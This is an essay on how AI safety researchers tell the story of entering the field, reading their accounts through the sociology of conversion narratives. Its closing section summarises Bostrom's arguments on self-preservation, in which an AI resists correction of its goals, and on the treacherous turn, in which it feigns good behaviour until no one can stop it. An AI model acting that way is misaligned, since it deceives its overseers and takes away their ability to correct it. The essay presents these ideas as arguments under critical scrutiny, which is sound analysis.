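# How AI Safety Researchers Tell the Story of Entering the Field

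## What a conversion narrative is and how scholars read one

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, and the people who enter it are mostly concerned with catastrophe or human extinction. The field is young and few of its members grew up expecting to work in it, so interviewers, colleagues and strangers often ask how they got there. Their answers tend to be similar. A website, a novel, a book, a career adviser or a startling new AI system changed their mind, and they took up new work. Sociologists call this kind of story a conversion narrative, a person's own account of how they came to hold a new conviction and changed their life because of it. They have collected such stories since the 1960s, mostly from members of new religious movements, and have argued for nearly as long about how reliable the stories are as evidence of what led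 the person to join.

Alex Turner, later a research scientist at Google DeepMind, has one of the plainer stories. Around 2016 he read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), an online novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky whose young hero applies scientific reasoning to magic. Around 2017 he read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. Turner was a doctoral student working on something else, and he changed both his research topic and his supervisor. The two books alone don't explain the change, because plenty of people read both and carried on as before. This account also leaves out what led Turner to the books and who he talked to afterwards.

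Among other things, it leaves out several overlapping communities. LessWrong is a discussion website founded in 2009 around Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning and AI, and the rationalist community grew up around it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says the community's epicentre is the San Francisco Bay Area in *Book Review*, which discusses Tom Chivers's *The AI Does Not Hate You*, the first book-length study of the community. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members came to rank AI among the world's most pressing problems. The movement gave rise to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation with a website, advisers and a podcast, named for the approximate number of hours in a working life.

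### A disputed word

Many AI safety researchers would object to the word "conversion" because it suggests that they joined a faith, when they hold that arguments and evidence persuaded them. Some religious people object to the word too. McKinnon, in *The sociology of conversion narratives*, notes that Muslims often prefer "reversion", since they believe that a person who submits to God returns to the state they were born in. Neo-pagans in a study he cites told the sociologist Erin Johnston that they had always been this way, although most had previously been active in other religions.

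Groups also set different rules for what makes a conversion "genuine", as Rambo (1989) observed. He concluded that scholars should describe conversion as people actually practise it and leave the judging to the groups. This descriptive sense is the useful one for AI safety because it covers a change of conviction that reorganises a life, whether or not the conviction is true, religious or well argued for. It would include a doctor who came to accept the germ theory of disease and therefore abandoned her practice to campaign for clean water.

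Snow and Machalek, who did most to define the type, identify converts by the form of their talk, whatever its content, so the type is not limited to religion. *The Convert as a Social Type* (1983) draws some of its best examples from Arthur Koestler and Ignazio Silone, who described their conversions to communism. Snow and Machalek thought occupations, psychotherapy and lifestyles would supply others.

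### Learning to tell the story

Early researchers took converts more or less at their word. According to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, the most influential model of conversion came from John Lofland's dissertation research on the beginnings of the Unification Church. Lofland and Rodney Stark published it in 1965 as a series of steps. A person feels acute and lasting tension, looks for a religious solution, reaches a turning point in life, forms bonds with members that outweigh bonds outside the group, and settles in through intensive contact with other members.

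James Beckford's *Accounting for Conversion* (1978), a study of Jehovah's Witnesses, made that trust harder to maintain. In McKinnon's summary of Beckford, the Witnesses' stories had an unusual protagonist, the Watchtower Society, which directs the Witnesses. The stories also had very little drama. Lofland and Stark's converts described a turning point, while the Witnesses described a slow, measured recognition of the truth as the Society presents it. Both features follow from what Witnesses believe about God and their organisation. A convert who tells the story this way shows fellow members that they have learned how a Witness talks. So when one group's members report a flash of insight and another's report years of study, the difference may come as much from each group's rules for telling the story as from what the converts experienced.

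McKinnon takes the point further and uses it to criticize Lofland and Stark. Drawing on the philosopher Paul Ricoeur, he argues that any story needs a breach in the expected state of things, and that stories of religious change commonly also have a moment of recognition, after which the ending seems to have been coming all along. The steps in Lofland and Stark's model fit this outline rather too well. Tension is the breach, the search is the middle, and the turning point is the recognition. The model may therefore describe either how people convert or how they build a plot. Lofland and Stark's evidence could not show which, because they had no comparable group of people who never converted, and almost everyone has had some frustration that a later story could begin from. McKinnon remarks that the same person would pick out quite different events from their past to win a job or to justify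 a divorce.

This does not mean the stories are invented, and McKinnon says that experience comes before its telling. Stories within a group can also resemble one another either because members learned a common pattern or because the same few things happened to many of them, and resemblance alone does not show which explanation is right. If half the people in a field read the same novel at nineteen, half of their stories ought to mention it.

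Turner's own writing shows a learned vocabulary. In *Swimming Upstream*, an essay posted on LessWrong, he describes realising that he was set to spend another four years on research he did not really want to do, under an adviser who disagreed with him about preparing safety measures for more advanced systems. He works through the dilemma with "goal factoring" (splitting an activity into the goals it serves) and "internal double cruxing" (staging an argument between conflicting parts of one's own mind). The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a rationalist organisation that runs workshops, teaches both techniques. He steadies himself with the Litany of Tarski, a formula from Yudkowsky's essays for wanting to believe whatever is true. A student from another milieu might have described the same weeks as a time of sleeping badly and talking things over with his sister, and the disagreement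 with the adviser would be just as real.

### Company and solitary reading

Converts' stories tend to dwell on ideas and inner states, but sociologists have repeatedly found that people join through acquaintances. In *Social Networks and Social Movements* (1980), David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson asked why some people join a movement when others who seem just as receptive do not. Roughly four in five of the members they sampled from Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement, had joined through someone they already knew. The main exception was the Hare Krishna movement, which recruited largely among strangers in public places. *Social Networks and Social Movements* attributes this to the movement's demand that members give up their outside ties, which left them unable to recruit friends and relatives. On this view, knowing a member matters more than having a receptive temperament.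 McKinnon, despite his doubts about converts' stories, accepts that later research has largely confirmed that most converts hear the message from someone they already know.

That finding doesn't fit easily with Turner's story, which involves two books and no recruiter, but one classification does include stories like his. In *Conversion motifs*, Lofland and Skonovd (1981) gave up the search for a single process and distinguished six patterns, each combining what the convert feels with the circumstances in which it happens. In mystical conversion, a person, usually alone, has an overwhelming experience, as in the story of Paul on the road to Damascus. In experimental conversion, the person tries the practices first and waits to see whether they work. Affectional conversion grows from liking the members, revivalist conversion from the emotion of a crowd, and coercive conversion from intense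 pressure.

The remaining pattern, the intellectual one, matters most for AI safety. A person investigates privately through books, lectures or broadcasts, under little or no social pressure, and comes to believe before taking any part in the group. In most of the other patterns, people take part first and believe later, so the way to identify the intellectual pattern in an account is to check which came first. Someone who read LessWrong alone for two years before attending a meeting fits it, but someone who first attended with a flatmate and read the essays later does not, even if both now give the essays all the credit.

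The intellectual pattern is fairly common in other settings. *Conversion Motifs Among British Converts to Islam* (2000) applied the scheme to the life stories of 70 British-born converts and found intellectual, experimental and affectional motifs in about 67% of them, and the mystical motif in about 14%. These figures still come from what converts say about themselves, so all the difficulties Beckford raised apply to them. People also choose motives that their listeners will respect. In a community that prizes argument, "the argument convinced me" earns more respect than "my friends were all doing it", and a teller may sincerely remember the first and forget the second.

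Turner's case shows how the two kinds of influence, reading and company, can mix. He may well have done his reading before he had any like-minded company. But *Swimming Upstream* places him at the CFAR house, among rationalists, a week before he sat down to decide what to do about his research, so other people played a part in his decision to act, even if he reached his beliefs alone.

### Rewriting one's own past

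The deepest difficulty concerns memory. Snow spent a year and a half as a participant observer among the American followers of Nichiren Shoshu and noticed that some members talked and reasoned quite differently from the rest. Attending meetings, or even professing belief at one, did not make the difference. Snow and Machalek worked out four signs of the convert from this talk:

- Converts rewrite their own biographies. They describe what they used to think as a misunderstanding, on the pattern of "then I thought, now I know".
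- They trace everything to one kind of cause. Followers who had once blamed parents, school or society for their troubles now blamed only themselves.
- They refuse comparisons. When a recruit likened the movement's way of recruiting to Christian witnessing, a convert of several years protested that the two were not the same at all.
- They act as converts in every part of life. One ambitious tennis player said that in his last two tournaments he had felt he was playing for world peace.

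McKinnon acknowledges that the list has had critics, but he finds that later studies of other groups have generally supported the claim about biography. That claim also has the most serious consequences. A new conviction changes what a person thinks is important, and so changes how they look back over their life. Some events drop out, and others acquire a meaning they did not have at the time. Snow heard exaggerations and some outright fabrications, but he and Machalek do not accuse anyone of fraud, since converts are bringing the past into line with what now seems true. Everybody does this to a degree, but converts do it more. Snow and Machalek therefore confront their colleagues with a paradox. A researcher who relies only on converts to explain conversion is asking people who, because they converted, can no longer see its causes impartially.

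Turner's essay mildly shows the first sign. "In hindsight," he writes, he had been avoiding the problem, but "was not yet strong enough to admit even that." That may be accurate, but anyone who had since decided that the problem was real and that facing it took strength would also see their earlier self this way. If he had stayed with his first topic and been happy, he might have remembered the same unease as a passing distraction.

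The paradox undermines some parts of an account more than others. It most affects claims about moods, motives and causes, which only the teller could observe and which the new conviction colours most. It matters much less for claims about whether a student changed supervisor, or which of two books he read first, provided that somebody can check them. It applies in full only where converts' own words are the only evidence.

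### Three questions to ask of an account

A reader can therefore ask three questions about any such story: what happened, what the teller believes happened, and how the occasion shaped what they said. A teller can be sincere but wrong about causes, or may give an accurate account that leaves out most of what they know because nobody asked for it.

The occasion is the easiest of these to overlook, and Turner has written for several. *Swimming Upstream* is subtitled "A Case Study in Instrumental Rationality". Instrumental rationality is skill at choosing means to one's ends, and the piece shows its techniques at work for readers who wanted to see them. In *Alex Turner*, a profile on the Future of Life Institute's website, he answered a question on a form about why he cares about AI existential safety, and he gave reasons rather than a story. He called AI a powerful technology that he thinks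 will go very wrong by default, and suggested that this may be the most important century in human history. He mentioned no novel or supervisor, because the question was not about how he came to care. In a discussion of how to interest people in Yudkowsky's essays, Turner emphasized HPMOR as perhaps the best way to make someone want to read them. He attributed his own absorption in the novel to luck and "a slightly addictive personality". He had also ordered specially printed copies for his younger brother, who was about to enter college.

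The three texts are consistent, but a reader of only the profile would conclude that arguments moved Turner, while a reader of only the comment would credit a novel and a quirk of temperament. The comment is also partly an invitation. McKinnon counts inviting the listener to repeat the teller's experience among the main purposes of conversion stories, and the brother's new set of books is a direct example.

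Turner's writings are the best evidence of what he believes happened, especially where he mentions something unflattering or beside the point of the piece. Establishing what did happen also requires university records, dated posts and messages, the recollections of the adviser who disagreed with him, and the histories of students who read the same two books and stayed in their fields.

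## Yudkowsky's account of his own error, LessWrong and rationalist fiction, 2000 to 2014

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing many later accounts mention, wrote the earliest full account of a path into AI safety. He published it as a series of autobiographical essays in September and October 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog for which he and the economist Robin Hanson wrote most of the posts. The essays tell how he spent some six years, starting as a teenager, trying to bring about a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any person. He had assumed that it would be good, but he came to believe that his design would have wiped out humanity.

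Turner could change supervisors and move into a field that already had employers and grants. No such field existed in 2000. Yudkowsky stayed at a small institute set up to build AI and changed his mind about what it should do.

### The plan of 1997

Yudkowsky begins his account with his childhood. When he argued against Judaism, his parents told him that logic has limits and that he would see the truth once he had more experience. He concluded that people who play down intelligence don't understand it. In 1996 he came across the idea of the Singularity, which to him meant the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence and the upheaval that would follow. He knew at once that he would spend his life bringing it about. Someone then asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, since intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person. The objection resembled what his parents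 used to say, and he dismissed it as denial.

By 1997 he had an argument. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008) he reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. Nobody knows whether life has a meaning.
2. If it has none, every outcome is worth the same, namely zero, and no action is better than any other.
3. That possibility therefore makes no difference to any decision, and one can act as if life were known to have a meaning.
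4. Humans have argued about the meaning for 2,500 years without finding it, so the problem is probably too hard for them and they need a superintelligence to solve it.
5. Anyone who objects that the superintelligence would wipe out humanity must think either that this would be right or that nothing is right, and in the second case they have no grounds for objecting.

Steps 2 and 3 borrow from the theory of expected utility, which ranks actions by the value of their possible outcomes, weighting each outcome by its probability. Let p be the probability that life has a meaning, and V(a) the value of an action a if it does. The expected value of the action is then

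p × V(a) + (1 − p) × 0

The second term is the same for every action, so it cannot affect which action ranks highest. Unless p is exactly zero, the ranking depends on V alone.

Yudkowsky later found more flaws in the argument than he could count. One is that the zero is unnecessary, since the term would also drop out if everything were worth 100. A more serious one is that he took "right" to mean whatever an argument could compel any mind to do, and assumed that without such an argument all outcomes are equally good. But people who want to stay alive still want to after learning that no proof could persuade an alien mind. For them the second term does depend on the action, most of all on whether it kills them.

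He tells the same story from another angle in *Could Anything Be Right?*, where he remembers thinking that killing people was probably wrong but that he couldn't be sure. He expected a superintelligence to work out the answer. He avoided thinking too hard about where the machine would get a procedure for discovering morality if nobody could write one into it.

### A small question and an unfinished story

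By 2000 Yudkowsky thought he had shown that nobody could legitimately quarrel over who built the superintelligence, because it would do the right thing whoever built it. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008) he recalls the thought that undermined this conclusion, which was that some people might prefer an AI to do particular things, "such as not kill them, even if life is meaningless". His answer was that if life is meaningless then nothing is right, including respecting people's preferences. But people with that preference would still have a reason to back a rival project that respected it, and the quarrel he wanted to rule out would return.

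He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding his work at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Atkins would presumably prefer not to die, whatever the truth about meaning, and Yudkowsky didn't want to accept his help on false terms. So he began designing a fallback morality for an AI, in case life turned out to be meaningless. He saw this as a patch to a plan he still thought was sound. But a programmer has to spell out a fallback in detail, and Yudkowsky had never had to do that with his idea of rightness. By his account, he got better at the problem because he was now working on it, whatever his reasons for starting.

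Over the next two years he made small concessions, none large enough to make him rethink the plan. He dropped a 1999 idea for an open-source "Manhattan Project" to build AI, but still expected the institute to start coding as soon as it had the money. With the fallback morality, which he called Friendly AI, he could admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then 20%.

In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky traces the break to a science fiction story that he had still not finished. He had been working on a chapter about how evolution produced human intelligence, contrasting blind natural selection with human foresight. Emil Gilliam, who had read the draft online, asked whether Yudkowsky's design for an AI might be too close to his picture of the human mind. Yudkowsky answered that engineers could probably never build a completely alien one. While working on the story, he then imagined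 a third case to compare with evolution and thought, a physical effect involving neither that forced a certain outcome to occur, along with whatever had to precede it. He concluded that each of the three "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible", and he called anything that does this an optimization process.

The idea undermined Yudkowsky's earlier view because he stopped picturing the AI as a person. When people talk about an AI's goals, they tend to imagine somebody who wants things and might, with enough wisdom, come to want better ones. Yudkowsky now saw a process that uses a model to link possible actions to outcomes and a utility function to score those outcomes. It takes the actions that lead to high scores, and no part of it checks whether the scores are right. A different utility function would steer the future toward a different outcome just as efficiently. On this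 view, his 1997 design would have turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. He doesn't spell out the steps from the general idea to this result, and one reader complained about that in the comments.

*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) dates the realisation to late 2002. Among people who wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do most of what a human mind can, writing code or claiming to be ready to write it earned respect, and saying "I'm not ready" meant losing standing. Yudkowsky says he had always worn a seat belt because he knew that he could die, but he had never felt that the future itself could. Now he did, and he decided to stop until he knew that it was safe to go ahead. He dates his training as a rationalist from that point.

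### How far the confession can be trusted

Yudkowsky's account clearly shows Snow and Machalek's first sign of a convert, a biography rewritten on the pattern of "then I thought, now I know". He calls his earlier selves Eliezer1997, Eliezer2000 and so on, as if they were characters. On his website he asks visitors to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named" Eliezer Yudkowsky.

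Yudkowsky admits he was not sure in what order the main events happened, "let alone what year". He could not bear to reread his old writing, and people who were present had already corrected him once. Others date the events differently. One reader commented that most of them had happened about a year earlier, and recalled his relief when *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky's book-length treatment of the fallback morality, came out around the start of 2001. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, on the LessWrong Wiki, puts the final enlightenment in 2003.

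The surviving documents establish that Yudkowsky changed his mind and roughly when. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, wrote that humanity's role in the cosmos was "to become or create our successors", an enthusiasm he later disowned. *Creating Friendly AI* shows him working on safety well before late 2002. It is harder to say whether he changed his mind in one moment, since only he could have observed that and his own essays differ. *That Tiny Note of Discord* describes understanding that dawned over years, while *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* describes a dam cracking and all the doubts coming through together. Both accounts could be true if the doubts were slow and the admission quick, and he says much the same himself. He also qualifies his choice of moment with "if I had to pick".

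Yudkowsky explains why he tells the story. He kept meeting would-be builders of AGI who had clever reasons for not thinking about safety, and he wanted them to see that his own clever reasons had been worthless. Nearly every episode ends in a lesson. He mentions one of these would-be builders, a man he more or less persuaded, who cried out that he had almost destroyed the world and what a villain he had been. Yudkowsky thought this was vanity. He refused to say that he himself had nearly destroyed the world, because that would have made him too important, but he also refused to treat his lack of working code as an excuse.

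Admitting a past error gives a writer some authority, because he has held the opposing view, argued for it well, and learned what was wrong with it. It also gives readers a reason to doubt his current views. In 2008, one reader asked Yudkowsky how far such large past failures had lowered his confidence in his present thinking, and remarked that he still wrote like a man who had never admitted a failure. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, doubted Yudkowsky's new strategy. Legg thought that anyone who tried to solve the safety problem without a concrete design for an AI would probably miss important things and finish after somebody else had built one.

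*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* revived the first of these objections in 2022. It observed that newcomers knew about Yudkowsky's achievements but tended not to know about his failed predictions. The critic's first impression was that some dramatic and overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage, both before and after his conversion. On reflection, the critic was not sure that so sweeping a claim could be defended. The 2008 essays still leave the 2022 objection open, because Yudkowsky's own report that he replaced a bad belief and a bad standard of argument cannot show that the new standard was good enough. His present case for danger has to be judged on its arguments, as it would be if he had never been wrong.

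The story spread anyway. *The AI Doomers*, a podcast episode from November 2025, uses it as the history of a whole movement. The episode starts with the Extropians, techno-optimists of the 1980s, and gives Yudkowsky the pivotal role in turning hope for superintelligence into fear of it.

### A student and a founder of Skype

Justin Shovelain began reading about AI safety around 2003, within months of the change that Yudkowsky describes. Yudkowsky and others were then writing on SL4, a mailing list about AI, threats to human survival and transhumanism (the hope of using technology to overcome human biological limits). At university, Shovelain chose computer science, mathematics and physics because he thought they would help him reduce those threats. He started a doctorate, then contacted the Singularity Institute, joined its fellows programme and gave up the doctorate. He later co-founded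 Convergence, a research organisation, and moved from technical work to strategy.

This is close to the pattern that Lofland and Skonovd called intellectual, in which people come to a belief by reading before they take part in anything. Readers of a mailing list can write back, however, and Shovelain does not say whether he did. His university records could confirm which courses he took and when he left, but not his reason for choosing the courses, which is what connects his story to AI safety.

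Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped found Skype, is a better-documented case because he has described how he entered the field several times over twelve years. His fullest short account is in *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, a 2023 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. At the end of his time at Skype, he "stumbled upon" Yudkowsky's writings and thought, "Holy hell." He met Yudkowsky in about the spring of 2009, looked for flaws in his arguments, found none, and then asked himself how he could help.

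In Effective Altruism Global's *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat* (2018), Tallinn said he was persuaded by the argument about recursive self-improvement. It holds that an AI able to improve AIs could improve itself, with each gain helping it make the next, and soon be beyond anyone's power to switch off. I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965, and Tallinn read Yudkowsky's version on Overcoming Bias. He gave some of the credit to programming, which had taught him what a fully specified thought is like. He checked arguments for bugs, and if he couldn't find one, he gave the argument some probability, whoever had made it.

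Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published a record from much closer to the event, consisting of notes from a phone call and the emails that followed. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wanted to know whether the Singularity Institute deserved donations. Tallinn said that the institute had been the first group to bring the problem to his attention, and he put the probability of people dying in an AGI disaster in double digits. The record agrees with the later versions on where Tallinn met the idea and how seriously he took it.

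Judging by the emails, "didn't find any holes" is a little too neat. Karnofsky suggested an AI that would only report, much as Google Maps gives directions but does not drive the car. Tallinn thanked him for "a scenario that i hadn't even considered". A day later Tallinn wrote that he had worked out the answer, and two days after that he conceded that Karnofsky was right to question part of it. So he was still finding gaps in the case two years after he had accepted it, and none of them changed his conclusion. This suggests that his checking was real, but that by then he was checking as an advocate. The notes are not a raw record, since both men edited them, and Karnofsky noticed that Tallinn had softened one of his own statements.

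Dario Amodei was on the same call. He thought the talk of friendly and unfriendly AI was so vague that it might not apply to what actually happened. When Tallinn compared the work to defusing a bomb, Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or one that looked quite different from what they imagined. Tallinn sincerely believed the argument, but neither listener was persuaded that day. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, an AI company in which Tallinn invested.

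Tallinn came to think that people take an argument more seriously when it comes from someone with a reputation. The philosopher Huw Price had heard the case for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final, many times before it moved him. According to Tallinn, Price wrote in the *New York Times* that he began to take it seriously when someone known for practical work in software did. Tallinn, Price and the astronomer Martin Rees later founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Max Tegmark, who he thinks was already quite receptive. He invested in DeepMind to have a voice there, after approaching its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, at a conference.

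On Manifold's *Jaan Tallinn*, a podcast recorded early in the coronavirus pandemic, Tallinn recalled asking the investor Peter Thiel whether he should recruit other wealthy people to the cause. Thiel told him that it wouldn't work. Tallinn talked to about a thousand billionaires anyway, by his rough count, and had "very little to show for it". Elon Musk and Dustin Moskovitz did take an interest, but independently of him. Stories of conversion almost never include how many people heard the same case and were not persuaded. Tallinn's loose recollection is weak evidence, but it suggests that even a famous advocate with a polished argument persuaded very few people who had not gone looking for it.

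### Essays, a shared house and a novel

Tallinn had found the essays on a blog. In February 2009, according to the Wikipedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, where readers of the essays, which became known as the Sequences, could write their own and argue with each other. Most of the Sequences are about reasoning, including probability, common errors of judgement and the ways people defend what they already believe. They include the autobiographical posts of 2008, which serve as a worked example. A reader with no interest in AI could start by learning a way of thinking from Yudkowsky, who was open about the conclusions it had led him to.

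In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Ozy Brennan writes that the Sequences attracted such readers with an implicit promise that there is an art of thinking better, and that whoever learns it can solve their own problems and join a small elite that will shape humanity's future. Brennan, a member of the rationalist community who interviewed ten people connected with its more troubled groups, thinks the promise is false and appeals most to people whose lives are going badly. Julia Wise, later a prominent figure in effective altruism, was among those who resisted LessWrong.

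Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he entered the rationalist community. He joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house, which was meant to recruit talented young rationalists. He told Brennan that he would wake up tired and remind himself that "the lightcone depends on me getting out of bed" and learning to program. (A light cone is the region of space and time that events here could affect, so he meant the whole future.) Other former residents and members of similar groups remembered driving lessons, a first programming job, games that trained people to judge how sure they were, and an evening when someone scrambled about thirty eggs in a wok.

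Blume says the belief got him out of bed. Brennan gives more weight to the housemates, who helped him turn it into skills and a steadier life, and contrasts them with groups that took in people just as idealistic and vulnerable and left them worse off. Both explanations may be right. The comparison is some evidence against the idea that the essays alone decided the outcomes, since members of all these groups had read much the same essays. But Brennan chose the groups because several had gone wrong, so we can't infer from them how LessWrong's ordinary readers fared.

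Yudkowsky began publishing HPMOR in 2010, a year after LessWrong opened. He explained his reasons to the science journalist John Horgan in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, saying that "nonfiction conveys knowledge and fiction conveys experience". A diagram can prove Bayes's rule, which states how far new evidence should shift a belief, but to make readers feel what it is like to reason that way, he said, he had to write a character who does it.

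The novel does this scene by scene. Its Harry Potter was raised by a kind adoptive father, an Oxford professor, and arrives at a school of magic expecting the world to make sense. On the train he gives Hermione a puzzle that psychologists use, asking her to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 by proposing other triplets. The rule is that the numbers go up, but she tries only triplets that fit her own guess, hears "yes" every time and gets the rule wrong. The lesson is to look for cases that would prove a guess false. Later Harry and Draco Malfoy test Draco's belief that wizards are losing their power because they marry people from non-magical families. The evidence goes against him, and Draco is furious that he can no longer believe what his father taught him. Harry tells him that becoming a scientist required giving up that belief.

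That scene is a conversion story of the kind Yudkowsky had told about himself, in which a clever boy follows his own tests to a conclusion he hates. The whole plot is similar, though AI hardly features in it. Harry's confidence in his own cleverness makes him dangerous, and near the end he takes a magically binding vow not to risk destroying the world.

Readers of the novel could easily find the essays. Yudkowsky posted the chapters on a fan-fiction site under the pen name "Less Wrong", and many chapters took their titles from ideas that the Sequences explain at length. A reader who wanted to know more about the number puzzle only had to search for the author's name. The book reached people who would never have opened a blog about bias, and it gave them a hero to imitate before introducing them to a cause. Turner recommended it for this purpose.

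Anecdotes like his show that some people took this route, but not how many. Estimating the number requires surveys, such as the one that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, later ran on how people first encountered these ideas. Anecdotes also can't separate the novel's influence from its readers' temperament. A teenager who enjoys hundreds of thousands of words about a boy who corrects his teachers may have been likely to end up on LessWrong anyway.

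### Workshops and summer programmes

Tallinn had become a donor and Shovelain a fellow through their reading, but LessWrong had many more readers than the institute had room for. MIRI, as the Singularity Institute called itself from 2013, began inviting promising readers to research workshops to spend some days working on mathematical problems with its staff. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a speaker from MIRI said one attraction of technical work was that it seemed to draw very intelligent people more easily than strategy did. He wanted the smartest people in the world to think about both, so he was starting a reading group on the nearly complete draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which some of the workshop participants were joining.

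Those participants may have partly reversed the usual order of the story by taking part before they worked out the larger beliefs. A mathematician who came for an interesting logic problem, and then read Bostrom with the people who had posed it, could later say truthfully that *Superintelligence* convinced them. They could easily leave out the workshop, because at the time it was only about mathematics.

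Ramana Kumar entered the field through one of these workshops while studying for a doctorate in formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that software does what it should. He remembers reading the Sequences in 2008, when LessWrong was getting started, but the site opened in 2009, so he either has the date wrong by a year or was reading Overcoming Bias. The essays introduced him to existential risk, and at the workshop he met people including Benya Fallenstein, who later worked at MIRI. He and Fallenstein won a grant from the Future of Life Institute for their research. At about this time DeepMind was setting up a safety team, which had considered him as a candidate and hired him in its second round. Tallinn, who had also read Yudkowsky, had helped to found the Future of Life Institute and had invested in DeepMind.

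From 2015 MIRI also ran a summer fellows programme, which John Wentworth and William Saunders both attended. Wentworth knew about rationality and AI safety in college, but neither was his main focus. He then worked as a data scientist for five years and became absorbed in the question of what makes something an agent that pursues goals, at first without thinking about AI. In 2018 he left his job at a startup, and MIRI researchers happened to publish *Embedded Agency*, a series of essays on how an agent can reason about a world that contains it. Parts of it strikingly resembled his own private research. He attended the summer programme, won a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future, and began to study AI safety independently.

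*Embedded Agency* appeared in late October and November 2018, which conflicts with the way Wentworth's story is usually told. In that version the essays came first, then the summer programme, then the grant in the autumn, all in 2018. Either the programme came before the essays or it took place the following year. The error is trivial, but it comes where a clear sequence would most help the story, when Wentworth has just quit his job and discovers that others have been working on his problem. The resemblance between the two lines of research doesn't depend on the date.

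Saunders read a lot of early rationalist and effective altruist writing while he was studying computer science. He then took a master's degree that had little to do with safety but taught him some machine learning, and spent a year and a half at Google getting better at it. After that, he attended the MIRI programme and interned at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. He began a doctorate in machine learning, left before writing a thesis, and moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to work at Ought, a research organisation, on ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. He later joined OpenAI's alignment team.

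Both men had met the ideas as students and then spent years in ordinary technical jobs, and neither describes a sudden conversion by a book. For both, the summer programme came just before their first paid work or training in safety. The timing fits the view that they were convinced by reading and found a way into the field through acquaintances. It fits equally well with the view that both had already decided to change careers and applied to the programme for that reason, since Wentworth had already left his job. MIRI chose its fellows from among people who wanted to come, so measuring what a summer there added would require following the applicants it turned away.

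## Superintelligence and career advice from effective altruists, 2014 to 2020

MIRI's reading group worked through a draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2013, and Oxford University Press published the book in the summer of 2014. It became a best-seller, though little of its argument was new. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) finds the argument in an essay that Yudkowsky published in 2008, and credits Bostrom with formalising one of its main premises in 2012. Of eleven AI safety researchers who described their paths into the field to one interviewer, three named *Superintelligence* as a strong influence on their decision to enter it, and three named the writing of 80,000 Hours.

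Bostrom's readers learn of a danger and then wonder what to do about it, whereas readers of 80,000 Hours usually want to do good already and are looking for the best place to do it. Many people were influenced by both, so it helps to look at which came first.

### What Bostrom argued

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at predicting events and choosing means to an end. A programmer could set a chess engine to lose as fast as possible, and a stronger engine would lose faster. Bostrom's best-known example is a machine built to make paper clips that turns the whole world into a paper clip factory, without malice toward anyone. The young Yudkowsky had assumed the opposite when he expected a superintelligence to work out what was right and then do it.

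A machine meant to prove theorems and a machine meant to breed roses have very different goals, but both would do better with more computers, more money and nobody able to switch them off. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, describes this idea, called instrumental convergence, as the claim that a wide variety of agents will find power useful for their goals and will therefore pursue it. The same reasoning gives a machine grounds to resist correction. If the owners of the theorem machine decided that it should breed roses instead, it would prove fewer theorems. That would be a loss according to its current goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

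Bostrom then argues that people are bad at stating what they want. A powerful machine told to make us happy might put electrodes into the pleasure centres of our brains. "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant," he writes, but it would still pursue the goal in its code. The chatbots of the 2020s can explain very well what people mean by happiness. *Varieties of Doom* counts this against Bostrom because, on its reading, he expected only a superintelligence to understand such things. A reader objected that Bostrom had allowed for an AI that understands us, and had located the danger in what the AI is trying to do.

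Engineers normally run a system to find its mistakes, then fix them. Bostrom gives two reasons why that might fail with AI. A machine that understands its position would behave well while it was weak, since its makers could still switch it off, and would act on its real goal only when nobody could stop it. He calls this the treacherous turn. A machine that can improve itself might also go from weak to unstoppable too quickly for anyone to react. If either is true, the makers have to get the goal exactly right before they run the machine.

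Philosophers have challenged the links between these steps. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* introduces a paper that reduces the case to two premises: that superintelligence is possible and would be beyond human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. Müller and Cannon, whom Häggström names as the paper's authors, doubt that both premises use the same idea of intelligence. A machine able to outwit humanity in every field could presumably also assess whether its goals made sense. One reply is that it could do this as well as any philosopher and still keep its goals, because it would use those goals to judge the alternatives. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* questions the step about power. Companies may well want AI systems that pursue goals in some sense, but not necessarily in the single-minded sense that gives a machine a reason to control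 everything.

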